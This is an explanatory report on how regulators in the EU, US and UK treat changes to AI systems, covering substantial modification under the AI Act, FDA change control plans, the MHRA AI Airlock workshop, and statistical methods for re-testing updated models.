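A system's purpose can also change without any technical change. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot, builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens when a company gives all its staff a chatbot and some people in human resources begin using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. The company may be gradually acquiring a recruitment system that nobody decided to deploy.

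### When the rules apply, and to which systems

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43 and 44 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they have little practical effect until the requirements they refer to apply. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. Article 25 is among the provisions it may limit.

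Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The recital also mentions changes of intended purpose, but the article mentions only design, so it is uncertain whether an old system put to a new use loses its exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

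A vendor that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, while a competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 must comply with all of them. If the older system turns out to favour men, retraining it to remove the bias might count as a significant change and bring in every obligation the vendor had avoided. The vendor would then have a reason to leave the bias in place, although laws against discrimination would still apply.

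This incentive will probably be weakest for vendors that build on another company's model, because they cannot keep everything unchanged once the supplier withdraws the old version. It will be stronger for a vendor that owns all its software and can leave it unchanged for years.

### A recruitment system and how it might change

Schnurr applies the rules to a hypothetical retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has assessed the system for that purpose. The retailer's human resources department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them. That seems right, because the system has a new purpose and the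 vendor never tested the model on this kind of data. The retailer would become the provider because it made the changes.

Most changes are smaller. Suppose the retailer adds no data or features but starts using the system for every job it advertises, from shop assistant to finance director. The purpose is still recruitment, and the Act does not specify how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before it counts as modified. Schnurr leaves this open. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" supports the stricter view that such an expansion can count as a modification, because it includes the specific context and conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If those instructions mention only entry-level jobs, ranking finance directors is a different use.

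Routine retraining is harder to classify. The department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which are the same kind of data as before, but results may still shift between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the old model shortlists 200 of each. The retrained model might shortlist 220 men and 180 women. The total is still 400, so a check on overall numbers would not reveal the shift. If the vendor planned the retraining and set limits on such differences, a result within those limits should not be a substantial modification. Without a plan, someone has to decide whether a gap of this size affects compliance, and the Act contains no figure for this.

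The department could also leave the model alone and use the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts towards a candidate's score, or to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. The vendor probably foresaw such adjustments, since it provided the settings page, but it may not have tested every combination. A sensible rule is to require a new approval for settings outside the range that the initial assessment covered, and a vendor could enforce that limit by making the software reject them.

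In Schnurr's last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so this looks like a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. The weakness of "foreseen" matters most here, because a vendor can easily foresee that a newer model will come out but cannot test it before it exists. At best, the vendor can commit in advance to tests that any replacement must pass.

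The vendor might want to try the new model on a tenth of applications before switching completely. Schnurr points out that this could count either as research on a new version or as use of a modified system. If it counts as use, the vendor may need a new conformity assessment before it can run the trial and find out whether the new model is any good.

The scope of the first assessment becomes a commercial decision because it affects which changes can be made later. A vendor that assesses its system for many kinds of job, a range of settings and a schedule of retraining does more work at the start, but it and its customers can then make changes within that scope. If the vendor assesses only one narrow use, the customer may have to assess any other uses or changes.

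### Proposals for a clearer test

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission had not published them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and appears not to have done so by early December. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk have also been slow to appear. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that a draft came out in May, after the Commission had missed a February deadline. Technical standards would help providers judge whether a change affects compliance, but only one, on quality management, has been published so far, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

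Schnurr proposes that the guidelines start with general criteria. Under these, a change is likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that create new or greater risks, or if it significantly alters the system's performance or properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. These criteria would cover the retrained model that shortlists fewer women, provided the difference counts as significant.

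He would add a catalogue of the places where such changes occur. It covers the model itself; the surrounding system, including tools, data sources and prompts; safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds; and the organisation, including who supervises the system and who monitors it after sale. Organisational changes are easy to overlook. If the retailer stopped having a recruiter review the rankings, the software would be identical, but the human oversight the vendor relied on would be gone.

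The guidelines would also list examples of changes that do and do not qualify. EU guidance on medical devices already does this for software, with a flowchart. Schnurr also recommends studying the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. That law defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. The draft's criteria for a software update include whether it opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Examples would be more useful to an engineer than another definition, though they will not cover every case.

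Numerical thresholds would make the rules even more predictable. The Commission already uses one for general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a modification that uses a third of the original computing power can create a new model. Schnurr accepts numerical thresholds where they are feasible, but warns that they should not favour one technology over another and that technical progress can quickly make rigid criteria outdated. For instance, a threshold based on computing power becomes less meaningful as developers learn to change a model's behaviour with less computation.

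Providers can also game thresholds. If an update needed approval only when it lowered accuracy by two points, a provider could split a large change into several small ones. The X-ray tool's slide from 90% to 84% shows that small losses can also add up without any bad intent. Schnurr suggests a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, as an option for the Commission to weigh against the extra work. The case for it is strong, because the review takes little work if the provider has kept the approved baseline and its test set, as it should.

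CERRE's members include businesses as well as regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Schnurr's advice that routine updates should normally need no new assessment would suit such companies, but the periodic review would add to their work.

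## Getting future changes approved in advance

A maker that expects to retrain its model can ask the regulator to approve the retraining in advance. In the United States, makers of medical devices do this with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and explains how the maker will test and release each one. The regulator reviews the plan together with the original product. If it authorises both, the maker can release any change that follows the plan without further approval.

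The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed plans for approving future changes in advance in 2019. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the agency evaluates a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, so important changes generally need further submissions. This approach works for a hip implant, but it is slow for a model that needs retraining whenever hospitals buy new scanners.

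### The legal basis in the United States

Medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market by three main routes. The riskiest need premarket approval (PMA). Most others use the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one (the predicate). The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. After a significant change, the maker normally has to file a PMA supplement or a new 510(k).

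In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer make a change without filing again if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA can attach conditions to the plan, such as performance requirements, labelling and a duty to give notice if the changed device does not work as intended. FDA staff explained in the *Final Guidance* webinar (2025) that section 515C covers all types of device and that plans are optional.

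The FDA published its guidance on change control plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary by two lawyers, suggests that the August text has the same basic design. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding.

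Section 515C also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A competitor that uses the X-ray tool as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, successive products could be cleared on the basis of a version the FDA had never examined. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

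### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. One of them, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it, the performance the maker expects afterwards and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. "We will improve the model as data becomes available" would be too vague, because no test could show whether the maker had kept to it.

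The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change, and covers four subjects:

- Data: where new images will come from, how experts will decide the correct answer for each one, and how the maker will keep test data away from the people who develop the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger the work, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
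- Performance: the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- Updates: how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the results.

The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Comparing it with the original guards against the slow slide described earlier.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests will control those risks. It must also cover the combined effects of the changes. For example, if a plan allows both retraining and new image-preparation software, each change might pass its own test but still cause problems when the retrained model receives images from the new software.

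### Which changes fit

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The maker can record smaller changes through its ordinary quality system. The FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable for a plan. The first is an improvement in measured performance after retraining on the same kind of data. The second is a change to the inputs, such as supporting a different make of scanner or adding the patient's age. The third is certain changes in use, for example a claim about a particular group of patients within the population the FDA has already approved.

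Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and nearly all should stay within its indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients it is for. The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the monitor still detects instability about as well as the original did. After one retraining, the maker discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another FDA example, the maker of a tool that analyses skin lesions may extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. Brown and Szewczyk report that the maker needs a new submission before the tool can use thermal images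 or be offered directly to patients.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, which the software makes without a human decision. It suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. This caution is sensible because nobody looks at the test results before an automatic update takes effect, so any weakness in the protocol directly affects the software in use.

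A plan must also state whether an update will be the same everywhere or vary by hospital or patient. If it varies, the maker must explain which local conditions justify the difference. Local versions may suit local patients better but are harder to check, because a single hospital may have too few patients with the disease to test its version properly.

### What users learn, and when the plan no longer applies

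The FDA recommends that a device's labelling disclose that it uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, how well the device performs and what data supported the change. The labelling should not mention planned changes the maker has not yet made, because a doctor might assume they were already in place.

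If a change is not in the plan, the maker has to apply the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission. If the change is in the plan but the maker cannot follow the protocol or reach the pass marks, the maker will probably need a new submission. Revising the plan generally requires one too. Releasing a change that departs from the plan can make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. A maker is allowed not to use its plan.

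If an update fails a test, the maker must record the failure and hold back the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the final guidance clarified that only an "unresolvable" failure prevents release.

### A plan for the X-ray tool

The invented X-ray tool is a good candidate, because its maker knows that hospitals will buy new scanners but does not know which ones or when. An outline plan might look like this:

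| Part of the plan | What the maker commits to |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Retraining the same network on adult chest X-rays from new makes or models of scanner |
| Not allowed | Detecting a second disease, reading children's X-rays, changing the type of network, or learning automatically in use |
| Training data | At least 5,000 images from the new scanner, added to the existing set; two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements |
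| Threshold | The maker may reset it between 0.40 and 0.60, but must fix it before seeing any test results |
| Test data | For each scanner, 400 patients with the disease and 2,000 without, from at least three hospitals that supplied no training images |
| Pass marks | On each scanner, old and new: at least 90% detection, no more than 5% false alarms, and a result within a minute |
| Release | Two weeks at two hospitals with results hidden from clinicians, then release to all, with new labelling and a new baseline record |
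| Rollback | Withdraw the update within 24 hours if a hospital's flags average fewer than 8 or more than 16 a day over a week, or if it confirms more than 12 missed patients in a month |
| Limit | A new submission after five updates or three years, whichever comes first |

The plan excludes detecting a second disease, even if the network could learn to recognise it without losing accuracy on the first. The tool would have a new purpose, and the FDA would have seen no evidence about how often it missed the second disease, how many healthy people it wrongly flagged or what happened to them. A maker that noticed during retraining that its model had begun to respond to the second disease would be in the same position as the maker of the intensive-care monitor.

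The pass marks apply to each scanner separately because a model can pass on average while failing on one scanner. If the retrained model finds 95% of patients on the old scanner and 85% on the new one, with equal numbers of patients on each, it averages 90% and would pass a combined test. The 90% mark also stays the same from one update to the next. A model that finds 360 of 400 patients passes, though its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 93%.

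The plan removes the wait for the FDA, but the test data still takes time to collect. Three hospitals that each see two patients with the disease a day would need about ten weeks to reach 400, even if they used the new scanner for everyone. The tool should not read images from that scanner until the retrained version passes.

The rollback rule uses the number of flags because it is available immediately, whereas a missed patient may not be discovered for months. A hospital with 200 X-rays a day should see about 12 flags a day, roughly ten of them false alarms. A daily average below 8 or above 16 over a week would be very unlikely by chance, so the cause would probably be a fault or a change in the patients.

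Withdrawing the update is simple for the old scanner, since the previous version has already passed its tests there. The new scanner has no earlier version to go back to, so the radiologists would have to read its images without the tool. The hospital must therefore have enough radiologists available to do this at a day's notice.

### How often makers use plans

Few makers have taken up the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The first came in the third quarter of 2023. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. Of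 the plans that included notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and 30% on direct contact with users.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher count, with plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. This is hard to reconcile with Dabek's total, which would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 together. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 in radiology in 2025 alone. The studies probably classified some devices differently. For 9 of the 34 devices examined in the preprint, the FDA's database conflicted with its published summaries. On all of these counts, only a minority of devices have plans.

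Most of the changes in those 34 radiology plans involved retraining the algorithm, optimising it or making it compatible with more equipment. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see them.

One company, IMVARIA, has published the results of an update made under its plan. Its Fibresolve software analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version used only the scan. The second adds another type of network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on the original model when those details are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions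 on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The new version found 37 of the 83, against 34 for the original, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, against 188.

The gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the original and show that neither its detection rate nor its rate of correctly clearing patients had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points, and it did both. For the X-ray tool, however, a 10-point margin would be far too wide. In a large enough test, a version that found just over 80% of patients could qualify, even though it would miss almost twice as many as before.

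### The AI Airlock simulation

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports change plans, but British device law does not yet formally provide for them. To explore how they might work, the agency used AI Airlock, a programme that examines regulatory problems using real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a round table on 11 February 2026 with participants from industry, clinical practice, regulation, academia and technology. They tried out a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant, then discussed change plans for three products. They gave opinions about hypothetical changes but did not update a working product or measure the results, and the MHRA has not adopted their opinions as policy.

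The flowchart begins with the product's intended purpose, which the delegates regarded as the main boundary for any plan. They found this boundary hard to apply when a maker had defined the purpose broadly. If a tool is for "all patients", extending it to a group that barely appeared in its training data does not formally change its purpose, but may change the risk considerably. The delegates agreed that moving from adults to children would probably need a new assessment, but disagreed on less obvious cases.

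The first product, DeepX AI's Dermosight, is used in pharmacies to help assess skin lesions for cancer. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the model may work less well for some patients. DeepX wanted a plan that would let it retrain the model as more data became available. Delegates supported the principle, within fixed performance limits. But DeepX might need foreign or artificially generated images, and regulators have not yet decided whether to accept these as evidence. It was also unclear whether DeepX could update the model under the plan if performance dropped after launch, or would first have to go back to the regulator.

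NHS Safe Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise patients' records. Delegates thought a plan could cover small changes to its prompts, but that switching to a different version of the underlying model would usually fall outside it. Because the same record can produce different summaries, a test has to measure how often they leave out something important or include something false. Clinicians check each summary, but delegates worried that these checks would become less careful as clinicians came to trust the tool.

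Eye2Gene, which is still a research tool, uses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. Its makers expect to add more genes. A fixed test set would gradually stop representing what the tool does, but changing it would make new versions harder to compare with the old one. The diseases are also so rare that collecting enough evidence about a new gene might take years, if it is possible at all. Delegates did not settle whether adding a gene would count as a new intended use.

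Rollback posed problems for all kinds of product. Delegates wanted plans to state when a maker would restore an earlier version and how it would tell users, but they warned that a hospital might struggle without the AI once its staffing and routines depended on it.

Delegates agreed that plans should track the combined effect of small updates, but did not say how much change should trigger a new assessment. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects the maker cannot monitor. They asked the MHRA to confirm that plans cannot cover a new purpose or a higher risk class, and to set expectations for test datasets and for telling users about updates. They also asked for templates, worked examples, rules on how monitoring results should affect planned updates, and alignment with other countries. Most of these were requests for decisions from the MHRA, which suggests that a maker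 could not yet be very confident that a British plan would be accepted.

### The position in the European Union

EU law is at an earlier stage than US law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the regulation (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*), but the proposal was still before the legislators in late August 2026. The AI Act already makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance. Non-binding EU guidance, MDCG 2025-6, explains how the Act fits with device law and also discusses change plans, according to *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union*.

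Neither the exception nor the guidance gives makers the certainty that section 515C does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of a planned change must be, and that its concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in device law. The X-ray tool's maker could therefore plan a retraining carefully enough to satisfy the AI Act and still need its notified body to review the result under the device rules.

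### Whether approval in advance is worth having

A plan can cover only what its maker can foresee. Freyer and colleagues make this criticism of the EU proposal. They add that experience elsewhere, including in the United States, shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The X-ray plan, for example, would not cover a better type of network that appeared a year after approval. Plans also take work to write, and a maker that expects to retrain only once may find it easier to file a new submission. This could help explain why so few products have plans, although Dabek and colleagues could not identify the barriers.

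Even so, a narrow plan can be worthwhile when the same kind of change recurs. If hospitals adopt four new scanners in three years, the X-ray plan saves the maker four submissions that would raise nearly identical questions. The maker and the FDA also settle in advance how much evidence is enough, which they would otherwise argue about after each retraining. Setting the pass marks before anyone has seen the results makes it harder for the maker to rationalize accepting a disappointing model.

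Broader plans save more work but require the regulator to approve things that do not yet exist. Even if every new version must pass the same test, the method used to produce it still matters, because passing rules out only the failures that the test measures. A new type of network might find 90% of patients and still fail on images with a pacemaker in view, which the old network handled well and nobody thought to test separately. The FDA does sometimes accept such changes, as in Fibresolve's plan, which allowed a new type of network, but there the maker had specified the addition in advance. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan's contents, the FDA can authorise the device without the plan.

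The most serious weakness is that the maker runs the tests and decides whether the changed model has passed. Makers also supply the test results for an ordinary submission, but the FDA reviews them before release. Under a plan, the FDA approves the method and does not intend to re-review the changes later, even when the maker files a new submission for something else. The rule on retesting makes this worse. Suppose a retrained model that is slightly too weak has a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. If its maker finds reasons to repeat the test twice with new patients, the chance of at least one pass rises to almost half.

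The FDA responds that makers must keep records under their quality systems, and that it can take legal action against those that depart from their plans. These measures are deterrents, but they take effect after release, when patients may already have been harmed. For the X-ray tool, an independent body such as a university hospital could hold the test images, run each new version on them once and publish the result. The maker would still save the time of a full submission, but it could not secretly repeat a failed test.

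## Re-testing a changed model

A retrained model almost never scores the same as the one it replaces, and part of any difference is due to chance in which patients the test included. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand how much worse the new version could be and still count as an acceptable replacement. Medical statisticians use a method called non-inferiority testing for this, because they often need to show that a cheaper or simpler treatment works about as well as the standard one.

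### Showing that an update is no worse

The non-inferiority margin, written δ, is the smallest loss in performance that the people responsible would refuse to accept. Suppose the X-ray tool's maker and its regulator set δ at 2 percentage points of sensitivity, which is the share of diseased patients the tool finds. With 730 diseased patients a year, a version that lost the full 2 points would miss about 15 more. Statistics cannot determine whether 15 is too many, because that depends on how serious a missed case is and on what the update offers in return, such as support for a new scanner.

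A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is unacceptable, meaning at least δ worse than the old one, and the maker has to produce evidence against this. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions are equal, and small studies rarely produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. A maker that tried both versions on 30 patients could truthfully report "no significant difference" and would have learned almost nothing. Thirty patients would nearly always be too few to pass a non-inferiority test.

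The maker can mistakenly accept a version that is exactly at the unacceptable limit. The usual practice is to hold the chance of this to a set level, here 5%, which is a one-sided error rate because only a loss counts against the update. The maker can also mistakenly reject a version that is just as good as the old one. Statistical power is the chance of avoiding this second mistake, so with 80% power, one in five equally good updates will fail.

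### How many patients the test needs

The simplest design runs the old version on one group of diseased patients and the new version on another. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities, each group needs

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

Here *z*_α is 1.645 for a one-sided error of 5%, and *z*_β is 0.842 for 80% power. If both versions detect 90% of diseased patients and the margin is 2 percentage points, then *n* = 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 2,780 diseased patients in each group.

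Running both versions on the same patients is much more efficient. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review for radiologists, calls this a paired design. Patients whom both versions find, or both miss, reveal nothing about which version is better, so all the uncertainty comes from the patients on whom the versions disagree. If ψ is the share of diseased patients on whom they disagree, and the versions are equally good, the formula becomes

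*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × ψ / δ²

If the two versions disagree on 5% of patients, *n* = 6.18 × 0.05 / 0.0004, so the maker needs about 770 diseased patients in total instead of 5,560.

A test on 770 patients might come out like this:

| | New version finds the disease | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the disease | 674 | 20 |
| Old version misses it | 18 | 58 |

The old version found 694 patients and the new one 692, a loss of 0.26 points. The standard error of that difference is about √(20 + 18) / 770, or 0.80 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives −1.58, so the true loss could plausibly be as large as 1.6 points but probably not 2, and the update passes. With this much disagreement between the two versions, the new one could have found about five fewer patients than the old one and still passed.

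The calculation is weakest at ψ, which the maker has to guess before the test. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for it. When both versions have 90% sensitivity, ψ ranges from 0, if they miss the same patients, to 18%, if their mistakes are unrelated. The test needs about 1,240 patients if ψ is 8%, and 2,780 if it is 18%. The maker can count disagreements in the first few hundred patients, without looking at which version was right, and enlarge the test if there are more than it expected.

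Real studies make the same kind of assumption. The plan for *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, which compares an ultrasound method with MRI, assumes 10% disagreement because two earlier studies found 10.1% and 8.9%. With a 5-point margin, a one-sided error of 2.5% and 80% power, the plan requires 350 patients. The formula above gives about 310, which is a reasonable but slightly low first estimate.

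At a prevalence of 1%, finding 770 diseased patients for the X-ray tool would take 77,000 X-rays, more than the hospital takes in a year. Ten similar hospitals could collect that many in under six weeks, but someone would still have to establish which patients had the disease, checking even those whom neither version flagged.

The change plan outlined earlier required only 400 diseased patients per scanner and a sensitivity of at least 90% on them. That threshold is unhelpfully strict. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% would fail almost half the time, while one at 88% would pass about one time in eight. A paired non-inferiority test on the same 400 patients with a 2-point margin would not help much, since a version as good as the current one would pass only about 56% of the time. Four hundred patients are enough for a margin of nearly 3 points. The maker should either collect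 more patients or admit that it is accepting a wider margin.

False alarms need a separate test on healthy patients, who are plentiful. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* treats the diseased and healthy groups as independent, so if each test has 80% power, a good update will pass both only 64% of the time. To raise the overall power to 80%, the maker would need about 1,050 diseased patients and a similar increase in healthy ones.

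### What a good average can hide

The X-ray tool's change plan sets separate pass marks for each scanner, because a good average can hide a failure on one scanner. Subgroup testing applies the same idea to any group of patients or images on which the model might do worse, such as an age group.

Testing each subgroup properly takes many patients. To prove non-inferiority with a 2-point margin in each of four subgroups, the maker needs 770 diseased patients in each, or 3,080 in all. Even then, an update that performs as well as the old model in all four subgroups has only a 41% chance of passing every test. If a subgroup contains just 77 diseased patients, the test can reliably rule out only losses of about 6 points or more. The maker should therefore choose in advance a few groups where a loss is likely or would do most harm, and set a margin for each that the available data can support. It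 can still look at other groups, but should treat a bad result there as a reason to investigate and a good one as weak reassurance.

New failures can also occur without forming an obvious group. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. In the table above there are 20. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

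NFR = Pr(new wrong | old right)

For the X-ray update this is 20/694, or 2.9%. A better average limits it only loosely. If sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%, the new version misses 80 of 1,000 diseased patients, and the old version might have found any number of those 80, from none to all.

Flips deserve attention even if the two sets of missed patients are equally ill, so that exchanging one for the other does not increase the total harm. Radiologists learn which kinds of image the tool handles badly and check those more carefully, but after an update it may make mistakes on kinds they check less carefully. Someone should therefore review the 20 lost images individually. If 15 of them show a pacemaker, the maker has found a fault that neither the average nor its chosen subgroups revealed.

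A maker can also reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues at Amazon gave extra weight to examples that the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would be more likely to agree with it on those. This works against one purpose of retraining, which is to let the model change, but it may be worthwhile for a tool that people already rely on.

### Regression tests for language models

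In ordinary software, one failed regression test means that a change has broken something. *CASPER* (2026) explains that this rule does not work for systems that contain a language model, because a new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases it previously got right. It proposes a method that looks for related groups of test cases that a change is likely to affect, so that developers can re-test those without running the whole test suite.

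In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much a model's answers can change when its overall accuracy improves only slightly. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics to successive versions of two small open models, asking each question ten times. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The new version was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%, and it got worse at law overall. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points but got worse at physics. A check that randomly shuffled the version labels could not rule out chance as the explanation for the number of Qwen losses, so the exact balance of gains and losses is uncertain. The reversals between subjects were statistically clearer.

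Repeating each question matters because a language model may answer it differently each time. Cacioli also compared the Llama versions in the more common way, with one answer per question. This method missed 42% of the questions on which performance had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it reported were noise. Asking each question three times was enough to make the measurements fairly reliable.

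High disagreement also makes non-inferiority harder to prove. With single answers, the two Llama versions differed in correctness on 329 of 1,997 questions, or about 16%. At that rate, the paired formula with a 2-point margin gives a required sample of about 2,550 questions, so even a 2,000-question benchmark would be too small.

It would help developers to know which questions a model will start getting wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this for six pairs of open models released between 2023 and 2025, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the old and new models rated the same text often improved the prediction, but no signal was best in every case. They then sent the riskiest 10% of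 requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Using the old model also loses some correct answers, because the new one has learned to answer questions that the old one gets wrong. Developers therefore still need to test the new model, even if they keep the old one as a fallback.

Some updates do much more damage. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compared versions of models that write Python code. Additional training on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, and merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%.

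*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen regression suite, a compact set of cases that covers the main tasks and every important failure seen so far. The suite runs automatically whenever someone changes the model, the prompt templates, the document retrieval method or a large part of the document collection. It checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias, but does not require identical wording. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) proposes that the company using a model group such tests by type of harm and block any update that falls below a set standard in any group. Chishti's early trials suggest that targeted tests can find declines in performance that overall scores miss, which fits Anthropic's experience with the word limit it added to Claude Code. However, a frozen suite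 can contain only failures that someone has already seen or imagined.

### How a series of passes can end badly

A 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable update applies to each test, so the chance of accepting at least one grows with the number of such updates tested. If a maker tests 20 updates that are all exactly at the unacceptable limit, and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

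In a more extreme version of the gradual decline described earlier, ten updates that each lose 2 points against their predecessor would take the X-ray tool from 90% to 70%, and it would miss 219 patients a year instead of 73. A properly run test with a 2-point margin makes that sequence very unlikely, because each update has only a 5% chance of passing. But in the paired test on 770 patients, an update that is 1 point worse passes about a third of the time. If a maker submitted 30 updates over several years, each 1 point worse than the version then in use, it could expect about ten to pass, and the tool would fall to 80%.

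Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep. Soon after the FDA first proposed approving changes in advance, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They treated every update as a new model with its own sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and less than 5 percentage points worse on the other. They compared six approval policies, repeating each simulation 50 times.

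In one simulation, the developer proposed 200 updates that looked like fair exchanges. Each made the model 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The developer alternated which measure got worse, so the model slowly declined on both. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then switched between declining and improving every ten rounds. The table gives the final sensitivity, and the results for specificity were nearly the same.

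| Policy | Rule for accepting an update | Slow decline, from 79% | Rise, then swings, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never accept one | 79% | 70% |
| Blind | Accept every one | Ends up useless | 71% |
| Reset | Compare with the latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Baseline | Compare with the original version | 78% | 75% |
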